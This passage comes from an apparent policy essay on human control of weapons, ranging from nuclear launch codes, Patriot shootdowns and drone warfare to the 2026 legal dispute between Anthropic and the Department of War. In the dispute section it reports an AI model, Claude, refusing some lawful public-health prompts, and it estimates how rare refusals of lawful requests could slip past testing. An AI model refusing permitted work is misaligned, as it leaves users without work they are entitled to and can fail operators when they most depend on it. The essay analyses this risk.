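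Blair (2015) replied by citing the Air Force's own manuals. In the 1973 version, the code switches are set to eight zeros "under normal conditions", and the launch checklist has no step for entering a different code. The 1978 version adds that step. Blair also quoted a declassified Strategic Air Command history that describes a project to remove the code from the launch centres so that crews would need a code sent with the launch order.

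Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, objects that Blair confuses permissive action links with "use control systems". The distinction matters for the history of the devices, but not much for who could launch. The SAC history supports Blair's central point, because a project to remove the code from the launch centres makes sense only if the crews already had it. Before 1977, the crews had the code to the lock that was supposed to restrain them.

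SAC changed this partly to save money. It wanted fewer crew members, who would have to work more frequent shifts, so it planned to let one of the two officers on duty sleep. This weakened the rule that two people must always watch each other, so SAC needed a technical safeguard. Bellovin adds that by the early 1970s officials had also recognised the danger from insiders. The code from outside arrived about 15 years after the first Minuteman missiles.

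### When speed and survival won

While Kennedy was ordering locks for Europe, some commanders already had permission to use nuclear weapons without asking him. Under *predelegation*, a president authorises commanders in advance to use the weapons in specified emergencies. According to the National Security Archive, President Eisenhower first did this in the mid-1950s for the air defence of US territory, and later supported broader instructions. The archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) reports that in late 1959 he approved instructions for a rapid nuclear response. The Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* reports that declassified documents suggest Kennedy and his successor, Lyndon Johnson, kept the instructions in force.

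Feaver and Geers write that up to seven senior commanders had such authority at some time between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations. In 1968 one plan still provided for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president was dead or missing. Johnson's advisers recommended that the plan allow a response against only one of them, and that the response to a conventional attack be non-nuclear.

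Predelegation is meant to stop an enemy from disabling the arsenal by killing the president or cutting his communications. Written instructions cost almost nothing, while making communications survive every possible attack would be prohibitively expensive. But a commander who may have to act alone must already have everything needed for a launch, which rules out a lock that only Washington could open. Feaver and Geers point out that such a commander could therefore make an unauthorised order look genuine to everyone lower down.

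Both approaches were in use during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The general commanding NATO forces in Europe had advance authority to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union attacked. In Turkey, where American warheads were mounted on Turkish-controlled missiles, the US commander had orders to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone launch them without Kennedy's explicit permission.

Eisenhower agreed to predelegation reluctantly, and the instructions kept some means of control. *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, in the State Department's collection, required the commander to warn the crews of manned forces that they might be recalled before reaching their targets. The United States reportedly planned to revoke at least some predelegation in 1976, but it is not publicly known whether any remains.

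*Launch on warning* is a less drastic concession to speed. The president orders retaliation after sensors report an attack but before the warheads land. A person still decides, but has little time and can't recall the missiles. In *NC3 Decision Making*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2019) gives this need for speed as one argument for letting a president decide alone. Another is that if several people had to agree, an enemy might think it could block retaliation by killing one of them. Here the need for speed discourages additional human checks but still leaves one person in the loop.

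In an article for the Arms Control Association, Blair praised the launch procedure for keeping the decision out of military hands, but warned that it could push a president into retaliating hastily. In *Loose Cannons*, Blair (2020) later recommended giving up launch on warning and building a command system that could survive an attack. A president could then wait to find out whether the attack was real.

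Feaver and Geers compare the automatic element in predelegation to the Soviet Union's "Dead Hand", or Perimeter. According to former Soviet officers, leaders could activate Perimeter in a crisis, and it would then check for nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the high command. If it detected both, a few duty officers in a deep bunker could launch rockets that broadcast firing orders to the surviving missiles. Soviet planners reportedly considered a fully automatic version and rejected it as too dangerous. The officers also said that guaranteed retaliation was meant to relieve leaders of the pressure to fire on an uncertain warning. These are the recollections of a few insiders, so they are weak evidence of the planners' motives. If they are accurate, even the best-known step towards automatic retaliation relied on people to prevent a false launch, and was partly intended to give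 leaders more time.

### Rules for AI in nuclear command

Governments have begun to write human control into rules about AI. According to the wiki article *Nuclear command and control*, section 1638 of the US defence authorisation act for 2025 requires that AI not undermine nuclear safeguards, the authentication of orders, or the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human action. At a meeting with President Biden in November 2024, Xi Jinping also agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. The 2026 White House memorandum on AI in national security is broader and requires every AI system that the agencies adopt to be controllable.

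The rule on positive human action applies after the president decides. It would not, by itself, stop AI from sorting the warning data or ranking the options he sees. A president with a few minutes and a high-confidence machine assessment might approve a launch without any real chance to question the assessment. Feaver's 2017 testimony did not deal with AI, but the reforms he favoured could also reduce this risk. He wanted presidents to have more time and better access to advisers, so that human judgement could make nuclear command safer, as long as the weapons stayed usable.

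The agreement with Xi is a political commitment, and neither government can easily inspect the other's command software. But both probably give up little by honoring the agreement, because a country whose forces can survive an attack gains little by removing the last human decision.

### How far does the nuclear case transfer?

Nuclear commanders welcomed human control when it let them launch bombers on doubtful warning, disperse weapons or manage with smaller crews. They tended to resist it when it could stop a weapon from firing, and civilians had to overrule them. Nuclear history therefore only partly supports the claim that commanders reward control.

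Conditions were also unusually favourable to tight human control. If a country's forces can survive a first strike, it can wait for a human order and still be able to retaliate. Wellerstein cautions that the argument for speed is harder to dismiss for countries with vulnerable weapons or poor warning, and mentions India and Pakistan. A military AI system that has to intercept a missile or stop a cyberattack is in a similar position, because a late response may be worthless. Feaver and Geers conclude that the always/never dilemma does not apply in quite the same way to cyber conflict, where attacks are constant and most are far less destructive than a nuclear strike. They add that defenders may need to be given some authority in advance.

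A nuclear error is also exceptionally harmful to the state that makes it. A state that fires by mistake can expect retaliation against its own cities, so it would bear much of the harm itself and has reason to prevent mistakes even if it disregards foreign deaths. By contrast, a company whose AI agent harms outsiders may pay for only a small part of the damage, and an armed force whose drone kills foreign civilians may pay nothing.

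Few states have nuclear weapons, and in nearly all of them a single leader appears to hold the authority to order their use. The weapons are physical objects that guards can count and lock up. By contrast, thousands of organisations can run AI agents, and anyone with a copy of a model's files may be able to remove its controls.

Requiring human approval takes little work when weapons are almost never used. The United States has used nuclear weapons in war twice, so its presidents have not had to authorise hundreds of strikes a day. A company that wants a person to approve each action of a busy AI agent has to keep paying someone to do it.

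The nuclear lesson that probably transfers best is that people work around controls that get in their way. Feaver describes a "paradox of control", in which tighter restrictions from above give subordinates more reason to find workarounds that their superiors may not know about or fully understand. According to Blair, Minuteman crews had been sleeping on duty for years, in violation of the two-person rule, before SAC decided to permit it. These crews were guarding nuclear missiles under some of the strictest procedures in any armed force. Office workers who approve an AI agent's routine payments all day will have more opportunities to cut corners, and usually much less reason to worry about it.

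## Do commanders prefer controllable weapons in conventional war?

Conventional forces fire their weapons far more often than nuclear forces do, so their commanders soon learn what harm a lack of control causes. A missile that hits a friendly aircraft kills the commander's own people, and a crew that waits too long for permission to fire can lose its ship.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US Army's Patriot system shoots down aircraft and missiles from the ground. Its computer classifies what its radar tracks and recommends targets. In one mode, an operator must approve each shot. In another, the computer fires by itself unless the operator stops it. The second mode exists because a massed missile attack could leave the crew only seconds for each target.

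On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border tracked a British Tornado jet returning to base. The computer classified the jet as a missile diving at the battery's radar, and the battery received no signal identifying it as friendly. The crew had little time to decide, accepted the classification and fired, killing both airmen. Ten days later, another battery's computer reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. According to Scharre's 2018 book *Army of None*, the battery was in automatic mode, so it fired once its crew had made the launchers ready, killing the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 pilot fired a missile at a Patriot radar that had locked on to his aircraft.

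Scharre returns to the case in *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), an essay for CNAS, the Washington think tank where he works. He notes that humans were in the loop both times, but that automation was part of why they didn't understand how the system worked. They could have stopped it but saw no good reason to. A Defense Science Board task force came to a similar view in 2005. It found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software, and it wanted them to be more involved.

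The automatic mode was designed for heavy missile attacks, but the task force also pointed out that there had been about 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy ballistic missile. At that ratio, even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms. If it mistook one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile, there would be four false alarms for every real missile.

After the second shootdown, the US military effectively took Patriot offline for the rest of the invasion, according to CNAS. Scharre considers this loss of trust even more catastrophic than the shootdowns. The decision is good evidence that commanders will give up a fast weapon they cannot trust. But they gave up little, because coalition aircraft already controlled the sky and Baghdad fell a week later. The Army kept Patriot, and Ukraine has since relied on it against Russian ballistic missiles, which are much harder to stop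 without automation.

### Missiles that gained an operator

In the 1980s, the US Navy fielded an anti-ship version of its Tomahawk cruise missile. It could fly about 250 nautical miles and then search for a ship with its own radar. The flight took roughly half an hour, in which a ship moving at 30 knots could travel 15 nautical miles. The missile might find a neutral vessel instead, and its operators had no way to abort the attack.

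The Navy withdrew the missile in the 1990s without ever firing it in combat. A common and plausible explanation is that captains could not be confident about what it would hit. But the Soviet Union had just collapsed, and the missile's main purpose had been to sink Soviet ships, so the Navy might have withdrawn a controllable missile too. The Navy later developed a new anti-ship Tomahawk from a version with a two-way data link, which lets operators redirect the missile in flight.

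The reason for preferring a controllable weapon is clearer with Brimstone, a British missile for destroying columns of tanks. An aircraft could fire several Brimstones into an area, and each would use its own radar to find a vehicle. In Afghanistan, where a vehicle might well be civilian, British rules of engagement required a person to choose the target, so the Royal Air Force could not use the missile there. In 2008 the manufacturer, MBDA, began adding a laser seeker to existing missiles. The crew could then point a laser at a particular vehicle, and the missile would follow the reflection.

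Britain therefore paid to add human control to a missile that already worked without it. The rules of engagement created the demand, although British commanders also had a military reason to avoid killing civilians whose support they wanted. The air force kept the autonomous mode and used it in Libya in 2011, when it fired a salvo of radar-guided Brimstones at armoured vehicles in the desert, where there was much less risk of hitting the wrong vehicles.

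Harpy and Harop, two Israeli drones that carry explosives and crash into their targets, are harder to interpret. Harpy circles over an area until it detects a radar signal, then dives at the source without further human input. Harop, its successor, also has a camera and a data link, so an operator can choose a target, or call off an attack and send the drone back to circling.

Harop's camera gives its operator more targets as well as more control. A defender can often escape Harpy by switching off the radar, whereas Harop's operator can look for the silent radar or attack something that never emitted a signal. Armies that buy Harop get both benefits, so its sales cannot show how much they would pay for control alone. The manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries, has also kept developing Harpy, so it presumably still sees demand for a weapon that needs no operator.

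### A pilot on the end of a cable

Drones carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande for the Washington think tank CSIS. Most depend on a continuous link to a pilot, who sees through the drone's camera and steers it into the target. If jamming, terrain or distance breaks the link, most of them crash or drift off course.

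Fibre-optic drones avoid jamming by unrolling a thin cable behind them. The cable carries the video back and the pilot's commands out, so there is no radio signal to block. Russian forces began using them widely in 2024, and Ukraine followed. In 2025 a typical cable was 10 to 20 kilometres long, and some makers offered much longer ones.

The drone carries the spool of cable in place of more explosives or a larger battery. The cable can snag or break, and the drone has to turn gently. Both armies accept these drawbacks to keep a pilot in control until impact.

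Armies may prefer human drone pilots for their skill rather than out of fear that an autonomous drone would attack the wrong people. A skilled pilot can recognise a vehicle under a net, fly through a doorway, or notice that a target is already wrecked. Cheap onboard software is still worse at much of this. The preference for pilots could weaken as the software improves, even if the software remains just as hard to correct or stop. Commanders who worried mainly about losing control would be slower to switch.

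### When human approval takes too long

A missile skimming the sea at 300 metres per second might come over a ship's radar horizon 25 kilometres away. The crew then has about 83 seconds to detect it, identify it and shoot it down, or about 31 seconds if it flies at 800 metres per second. The Phalanx gun, the last defence on many US ships, fires only when a missile is within a couple of kilometres, and the slower missile covers that distance in about seven seconds. Phalanx can therefore detect, track and fire on a missile by itself.

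A weapon that can fire automatically does not help if nobody has turned it on. In May 1987, an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles, killing 37 sailors. The crew had left the ship's Phalanx gun on standby and had no time to correct the mistake, though an automatic response might not have protected the ship.

A crew can still control an automatic defence, mostly by making decisions before the attack. On US warships with the Aegis combat system, for example, the crew can set rules for which tracks the system may engage automatically, such as only objects coming in low and fast from a particular direction. Officers can then watch the system and switch it off. This keeps a human on the loop, but it works only if the rules fit the situation, since no one has time to consider each shot.

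Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 version exempts some defensive weapons that operators supervise, including ones that protect unmanned vehicles, as long as they target equipment rather than people. The exemption makes sense for incoming missiles, but a system can mistake a crewed aircraft for a missile, as the Patriot battery did when it shot down the Tornado with two people aboard.

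### What jamming does to control

Jamming gives armies in Ukraine a different reason to automate, because an operator may have plenty of time to decide but no way to send the decision. The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, reported in early 2025 that 60% to 80% of Ukrainian first-person-view drones failed to reach their targets. Jamming, technical faults and pilot error were among the causes.

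One response to jamming is *terminal guidance*. The pilot marks a target on the video feed, and the drone's software tracks it for the last part of the flight, so the attack continues even if jamming cuts the link. The pilot still chooses the target, but once the link is cut, they can't call off the attack if a civilian walks into view.

In an earlier CSIS study (2025), Bondar estimated that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. That would reduce the number of drones an army needs for each hit from between five and ten to fewer than two. These estimates come from the field rather than a controlled trial, and drones with better software may also have better pilots or easier targets. Even half the reported improvement, though, would give commanders a strong reason to choose drones with autonomous navigation.

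Automation would also reduce the number of people needed. According to CSIS, Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones every month, and a typical strike with one first-person-view drone takes three to six people, including a pilot, a sensor operator and a commander who decides whether to attack. Human control at this scale takes many people even when the radio link works, and Bondar and Mande call software "the only way out".

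So far, armies have given up less control than these pressures might suggest. Bondar and Mande write that nobody has fielded a drone that can plan its route, find a target and choose how to strike it entirely by itself, and that Russia's V2U comes closest. They later write that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine", which is hard to reconcile with the first statement. They are more specific about narrower functions, such as automatic target recognition and navigation assistance, which Ukrainian forces already use routinely.

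Commanders may value control less when they attack fixed targets, as with the larger drones that Russia fires at Ukrainian cities. Russia launched about 5,300 Shahed-type drones in October 2025, along with 222 cruise and ballistic missiles. Most drones of this type have flown to coordinates chosen before launch. An attacker gains little from steering a weapon towards a power station, because the target cannot move. An attacker who is also indifferent to the people living nearby gains little from being able to call the weapon off.

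The same difference appears in cyber weapons, which their makers may be unable to control once they spread. CNAS contrasts Stuxnet, which targeted Iranian centrifuges, with Russia's NotPetya. Stuxnet reached computers in 150 countries, but its designers built in safeguards that prevented collateral damage. NotPetya had no such safeguards and caused $10 billion in damage worldwide. Companies with no part in the war bore much of that loss, so Russia had little reason to prevent it.

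### The Pentagon decides that delay is the danger

American officials still promise human control, but since January 2026 they have changed what their subordinates have to justify. Hegseth's AI strategy, which treats slowness as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board". Under the strategy, the Department of War gives this board the power to waive requirements that are not in statute. Its AI office has to rank projects by speed and impact and report on them every month. The strategy also has measures of use and "mission impact", but none of how easily an operator can notice a fault or stop the system. (It also requires AI contracts to permit "any lawful use", a term at the centre of the dispute with Anthropic.)

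Scharre supports faster adoption and praises the strategy's focus on speed. He blames the military's slowness on bureaucracy, slow purchasing and a culture that resists change, rather than on safety rules. He expects militaries to want rules for AI anyway, because they "will want to ensure their weapons function as intended". But he writes that the department's processes for assuring that AI works "will need to catch up".

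Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, makes a similar argument in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* (2026). He is not very worried about a new version of the directive because he trusts the military to put reliability first. He still wants Congress to establish in law that humans have a central role in decisions about force. These positions are compatible because a weapon can be reliable without a person choosing its targets.

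Both men know the institution well, though both also helped to write its rules. Scharre led the group that drafted the original directive in 2012, according to Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*. Evidence from people building the systems is less reassuring. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, questioned officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. As KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) recounts, the officials gave these answers:

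- Six had identified risks in using their systems in operations.
- Four said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI.
- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

Monitoring is half of controllability, so the last answer matters most here. Ten projects are a small sample, some were at an early stage, and most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the principles. But the office that helps to teach those principles had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and the investigators thought it was unlikely to fill the rest. If commanders strongly demanded control, the Pentagon would probably spend more on the staff who help to provide it.

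Military doctrine is also moving from a human in the loop towards a human on the loop. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report, describes a revision of the doctrine the Pentagon approved in April 2026 without announcing it. The new text envisages systems in which AI starts an action and people monitor it, and warns that the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight and keeps commanders responsible for what their forces strike. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions".

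Some senior officers are themselves cautious. Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, told a conference that troops "have to be very careful" about bringing AI into the use of lethal force, according to AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Other defence leaders have made the competitive-necessity argument that the United States may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.

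### The missing update to Directive 3000.09

Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to be controllable, but the amount of human oversight depends on the situation. It does not ban these weapons or require a person to approve every shot. Their design must let commanders and operators use "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Operators must be able to understand the system's status and have clear procedures for turning its functions on and off. According to AGORA's summary, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, people must also be able to intervene if the weapon starts to behave in unintended ways.

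In June 2026, Trump's memorandum on AI in national security gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The deadline passed in early September, but no new text appears to be public, so nobody outside the government can tell whether the directive has been updated or whether any update loosens or tightens these requirements.

CSIS wants a new version to cover both weapons and the software that chooses targets and sends weapons to attack them. Otherwise, an army could keep a human in charge of each drone while unreviewed software makes the important choices. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favours an update over a complete rewrite, but considers the lack of agreement about what "autonomous weapons" means a serious gap.

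Outsiders have never been able to judge how well the directive works, or whether it has stopped any dangerous weapons. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through the review. A bill before the Senate would require the department to report incidents with autonomous weapons to Congress and would put some of the directive's testing rules into law. A board can waive any rule not set by statute, so the bill would also protect those testing rules from waiver.

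### A signature for every refusal

In September, Hegseth applied the strategy's view of delay to counter-drone weapons. He signed a memo that requires approval authorities to treat delay as an operational risk, according to a Pentagon announcement published in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Under the memo, lawyers should generally finish a weapon's legal review within 10 days of receiving the information they need. A service may not repeat a safety review that another service has done for the same system and use, unless a change has created a new risk.

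Some of the changes in Hegseth's counter-drone memo could speed up work without weakening control, since a second identical review may find nothing new. The memo does not change the rules for operating the weapons. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, buying a system counts as a success only once operators can use it lawfully and safely.

But an official who refuses a request has to sign an explanation and send it to a joint task force. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a corrected version of the memo from November tells officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". An official who is unsure about a weapon will find it easier to approve than to refuse. This pressure to approve is reasonable if earlier officials refused too often because nobody blamed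 them for the drones that got through, but dangerous if their doubts were sound.

Hegseth then extended the push for speed to unmanned weapons generally. On 30 September he created Project Agincourt, a team to set up an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the team aims to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command ready for initial operations by 1 October. The approved mission is to build unmanned forces that are "scalable" and "cost-effective" and to win "the cost exchange", meaning that fighting should cost the enemy more than it costs the United States. The mission statement does not mention control.

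This omission proves little, because mission statements are short and the new command would presumably still have to follow Directive 3000.09. The power to test weapons could matter more. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that the project's office is to design a purchasing process that emphasises rapid testing and fielding. A Senate proposal would give a similar command authority over operational tests. Testers close to the troops may find practical faults sooner, but a command whose success depends on fielding drones quickly would also decide whether the drones were ready.

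The Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group began in late 2025 with $225 million. For 2027, the Pentagon requested about $54 billion for the group, about 240 times as much.

### Central control in China's military

China's armed forces answer to the Communist Party, and political commissars share authority with commanders. Party leaders therefore have a political reason, as well as a military one, to keep decisions away from machines. In 2024 the South China Morning Post reported that researchers at China's National Defence University had built an AI commander for simulated battles but confined it to the laboratory, because the Party does not let AI lead troops.

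Chinese defence experts also doubt the technology. Sam Bresnick, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reviewed 59 Chinese-language articles for a 2024 study. He found that many authors worried about whether AI systems were trustworthy and secure enough for war.

A desire for central control can also be a reason to favour autonomous weapons. Official Chinese publications have criticised officers who cannot judge a situation or make decisions. Leaders in Beijing who distrust junior officers might prefer to hand decisions in the field to a machine that follows headquarters' plan, particularly if jamming would otherwise leave those officers to act alone.

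China could support a ban on autonomous weapons, as it has described them, and still build drones that attack without human approval. Its 2018 paper for UN talks on autonomous weapons listed "impossibility for termination" as one of their basic features. A drone that chose its own targets but had an off switch would not fit that description.

All of this evidence comes from articles, diplomacy and a laboratory. It shows that Chinese military thinkers care about control from the top, but it does not show what the armed forces would do in a war if waiting for headquarters meant losing.

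### Which tasks reward control?

Commanders' choices depend largely on whether a delay or a mistake would hurt their own side more. The table applies this to the cases above, but its entries for the harm from mistakes are judgements rather than measurements.

| Task | Cost of delay to the attacker or defender | Cost of a mistake to the same side | Arrangement that tends to win |
|---|---|---|---|
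| Attacking vehicles among civilians whose support matters | Usually low | High | A person chooses each target |
| Long-range attack in waters with neutral ships | Moderate | High | A data link lets people redirect the missile |
| Defending a ship against incoming missiles | Very high | Low if no friendly aircraft are near | People set the rules and the system fires |
| Attacking front-line vehicles under heavy jamming | High, because the link may fail | Usually low | A person marks the target and software finishes the attack |
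| Bombarding a fixed target in an enemy city | Low | Low if the attacker ignores civilian deaths | A preset target and no control after launch |

One weapon can fall under different rows of the table in the same week. Patriot's automatic mode is valuable during a missile barrage and dangerous when most of the aircraft overhead are friendly. Its commanders needed to know which situation they were in and switch modes in time, so the most useful form of control was probably the ability to adjust how much the system did on its own.

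Technology can also shift the balance between human control and autonomy. A jam-resistant link makes human control easier to maintain, as the fibre-optic cable did within its range, while better target recognition makes a pilot less necessary. Neither change affects how much commanders care about civilians on the other side. Where they care little, battlefield competition gives them almost no reason to accept the drawbacks of control that would protect those civilians.

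## Who gets to control a military AI system?

Commanders who want a controllable AI system usually want to control it themselves. The company that built it, legislators and judges may also want a say in its use. A buyer's demand for control can therefore conflict with limits others set. This happened in 2026 between the US Department of War and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. Their dispute began over contract terms and led to opposite results in two federal courts.

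### From a contract to a ban

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Department of Defense awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Military users had a looser usage policy than ordinary customers. It allowed offensive cyber operations and analysing foreign intelligence, but not lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The department knew about these limits when it gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

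That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform. The department wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In January 2026 Hegseth's AI strategy made "any lawful use" a required term in all the department's contracts for AI services. Under this term the law still limits what the military may do with a model, but the vendor cannot add its own limits.

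Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company three days to accept the term. If it refused, he would designate it a *supply-chain risk*, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier whose products might endanger its systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated the company as a danger to national security and the second as essential.

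Amodei refused. On 27 February Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. On 2 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, wrote a memo describing Anthropic as an "unacceptable national security threat". Hegseth signed formal designations under two statutes on 3 March, and his department then set a 180-day deadline for removing Claude from its systems. Yet on 4 March Michael emailed Amodei to say "I think we are very close here".

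### What each side feared

In his memo, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations", and wrote that the company wanted an approval role in operations. He later said that at a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders had told the department it would have to call them in real time for an exception to either limit. If that is accurate, it would worry commanders. However, Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy.

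The claim about disabling Claude failed in court. Anthropic gave the court unrebutted evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the department has deployed it, and cannot see what users type. A deployed model does not change, so to update it Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the department and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it.

The government then cited a different risk. Anthropic said in a filing, quoted in Law&Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'*, that Hegseth had dropped the "operational veto" idea and now feared the company would secretly build limits into a future model before delivering it. Lawfare also reported that the government was worried about undisclosed guardrails.

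This fear is more plausible, because a vendor can influence a model in the field without a remote switch. If training has taught the model to refuse certain requests, every copy will refuse them, so the vendor still steers a system it can no longer monitor or stop. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Nothing in the court record suggests that anyone suspected malice. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, but in combat even a quick fix may come too late.

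Testing may not reveal in advance that a model will refuse some lawful requests. Suppose a model refuses one lawful request in 100,000. A test with 10,000 typical requests has about a 90% chance of finding no refusals. If the armed forces then make 50,000 requests a day, the model will refuse a lawful one about every two days. Most of these refusals would be a nuisance, but one could come during an attack.

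Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons mainly because of reliability. Amodei told the department that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. On surveillance, the company argued that AI can do things existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*, Amodei accepted that the military makes operational decisions and said the exceptions concerned only "high-level usage areas".

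A more reliable model would weaken the case against autonomous weapons but would make mass surveillance easier. Anthropic also told the court that giving up its limits would contradict its "deeply held values", so it was not just waiting for the models to improve.

Anthropic and the department may have been closer on weapons than their public statements suggest. Commanders have their own reasons to avoid unreliable weapons, and Directive 3000.09 already requires officials to review many autonomous ones. Anthropic wanted a contractual right to say that Claude was not ready, but the department wanted to make that judgement itself.

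### Two statutes and two results

Hegseth used two statutes that define a supply-chain risk in similar but not identical words.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do to a system | Sabotage it, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage it, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
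| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court |
| Result | Judge Lin set the designation aside on 27 August 2026 | The court upheld the designation 2–1 on 25 September 2026 |

Congress enacted section 3252 after becoming concerned in 2010 that global supply chains left military networks open to attack. The department's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Lin held that Anthropic did not fit the definition, because it had openly insisted on contract terms and offered to help the department move to another vendor. She also found that Hegseth had acted arbitrarily, and that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism and denied the company a fair process.

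Section 4713 comes from a 2018 law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. Anthropic trains Claude not to perform certain tasks. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority, Judge Gregory Katsas joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that this is "manipulating" the product's design and operation under Section 4713. They read the word in its plain sense, which does not always imply a bad motive. Katsas had "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions", according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but held that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

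He also thought the department's fear was reasonable. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes him on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down unexpectedly and causing important operations to fail.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that "otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list that includes sabotage and malicious acts, so it should cover only manipulation that is similarly subversive or deceptive. On the majority's reading, she warned, the government could designate any contractor that enforces restrictions it dislikes, even lawful ones applied in good faith. (The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* has her arguing that Anthropic did fall within the definition, which appears to be an error.)

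The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, because section 3252 requires something closer to hostile intent. But the courts also disagreed about retaliation, which the wording of the statutes does not explain. Lin concluded that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them, and took the department's willingness to keep negotiating after the ban as a sign that it did not really fear sabotage. The D.C. Circuit found that officials had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, and noted that the department had kept doing business with the company during its years of public advocacy on AI safety.

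National Law Review suggests that, under the majority's reading, the government could now designate a software company merely because the company can send out updates or cut off customers who don't pay. If so, ordinary vendor control would become a liability for anyone selling to the government.

The D.C. Circuit's ruling lets the department remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department. That ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government, and Lin's ruling blocked Trump's wider ban.

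On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the panel had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

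### The rule on fielded systems

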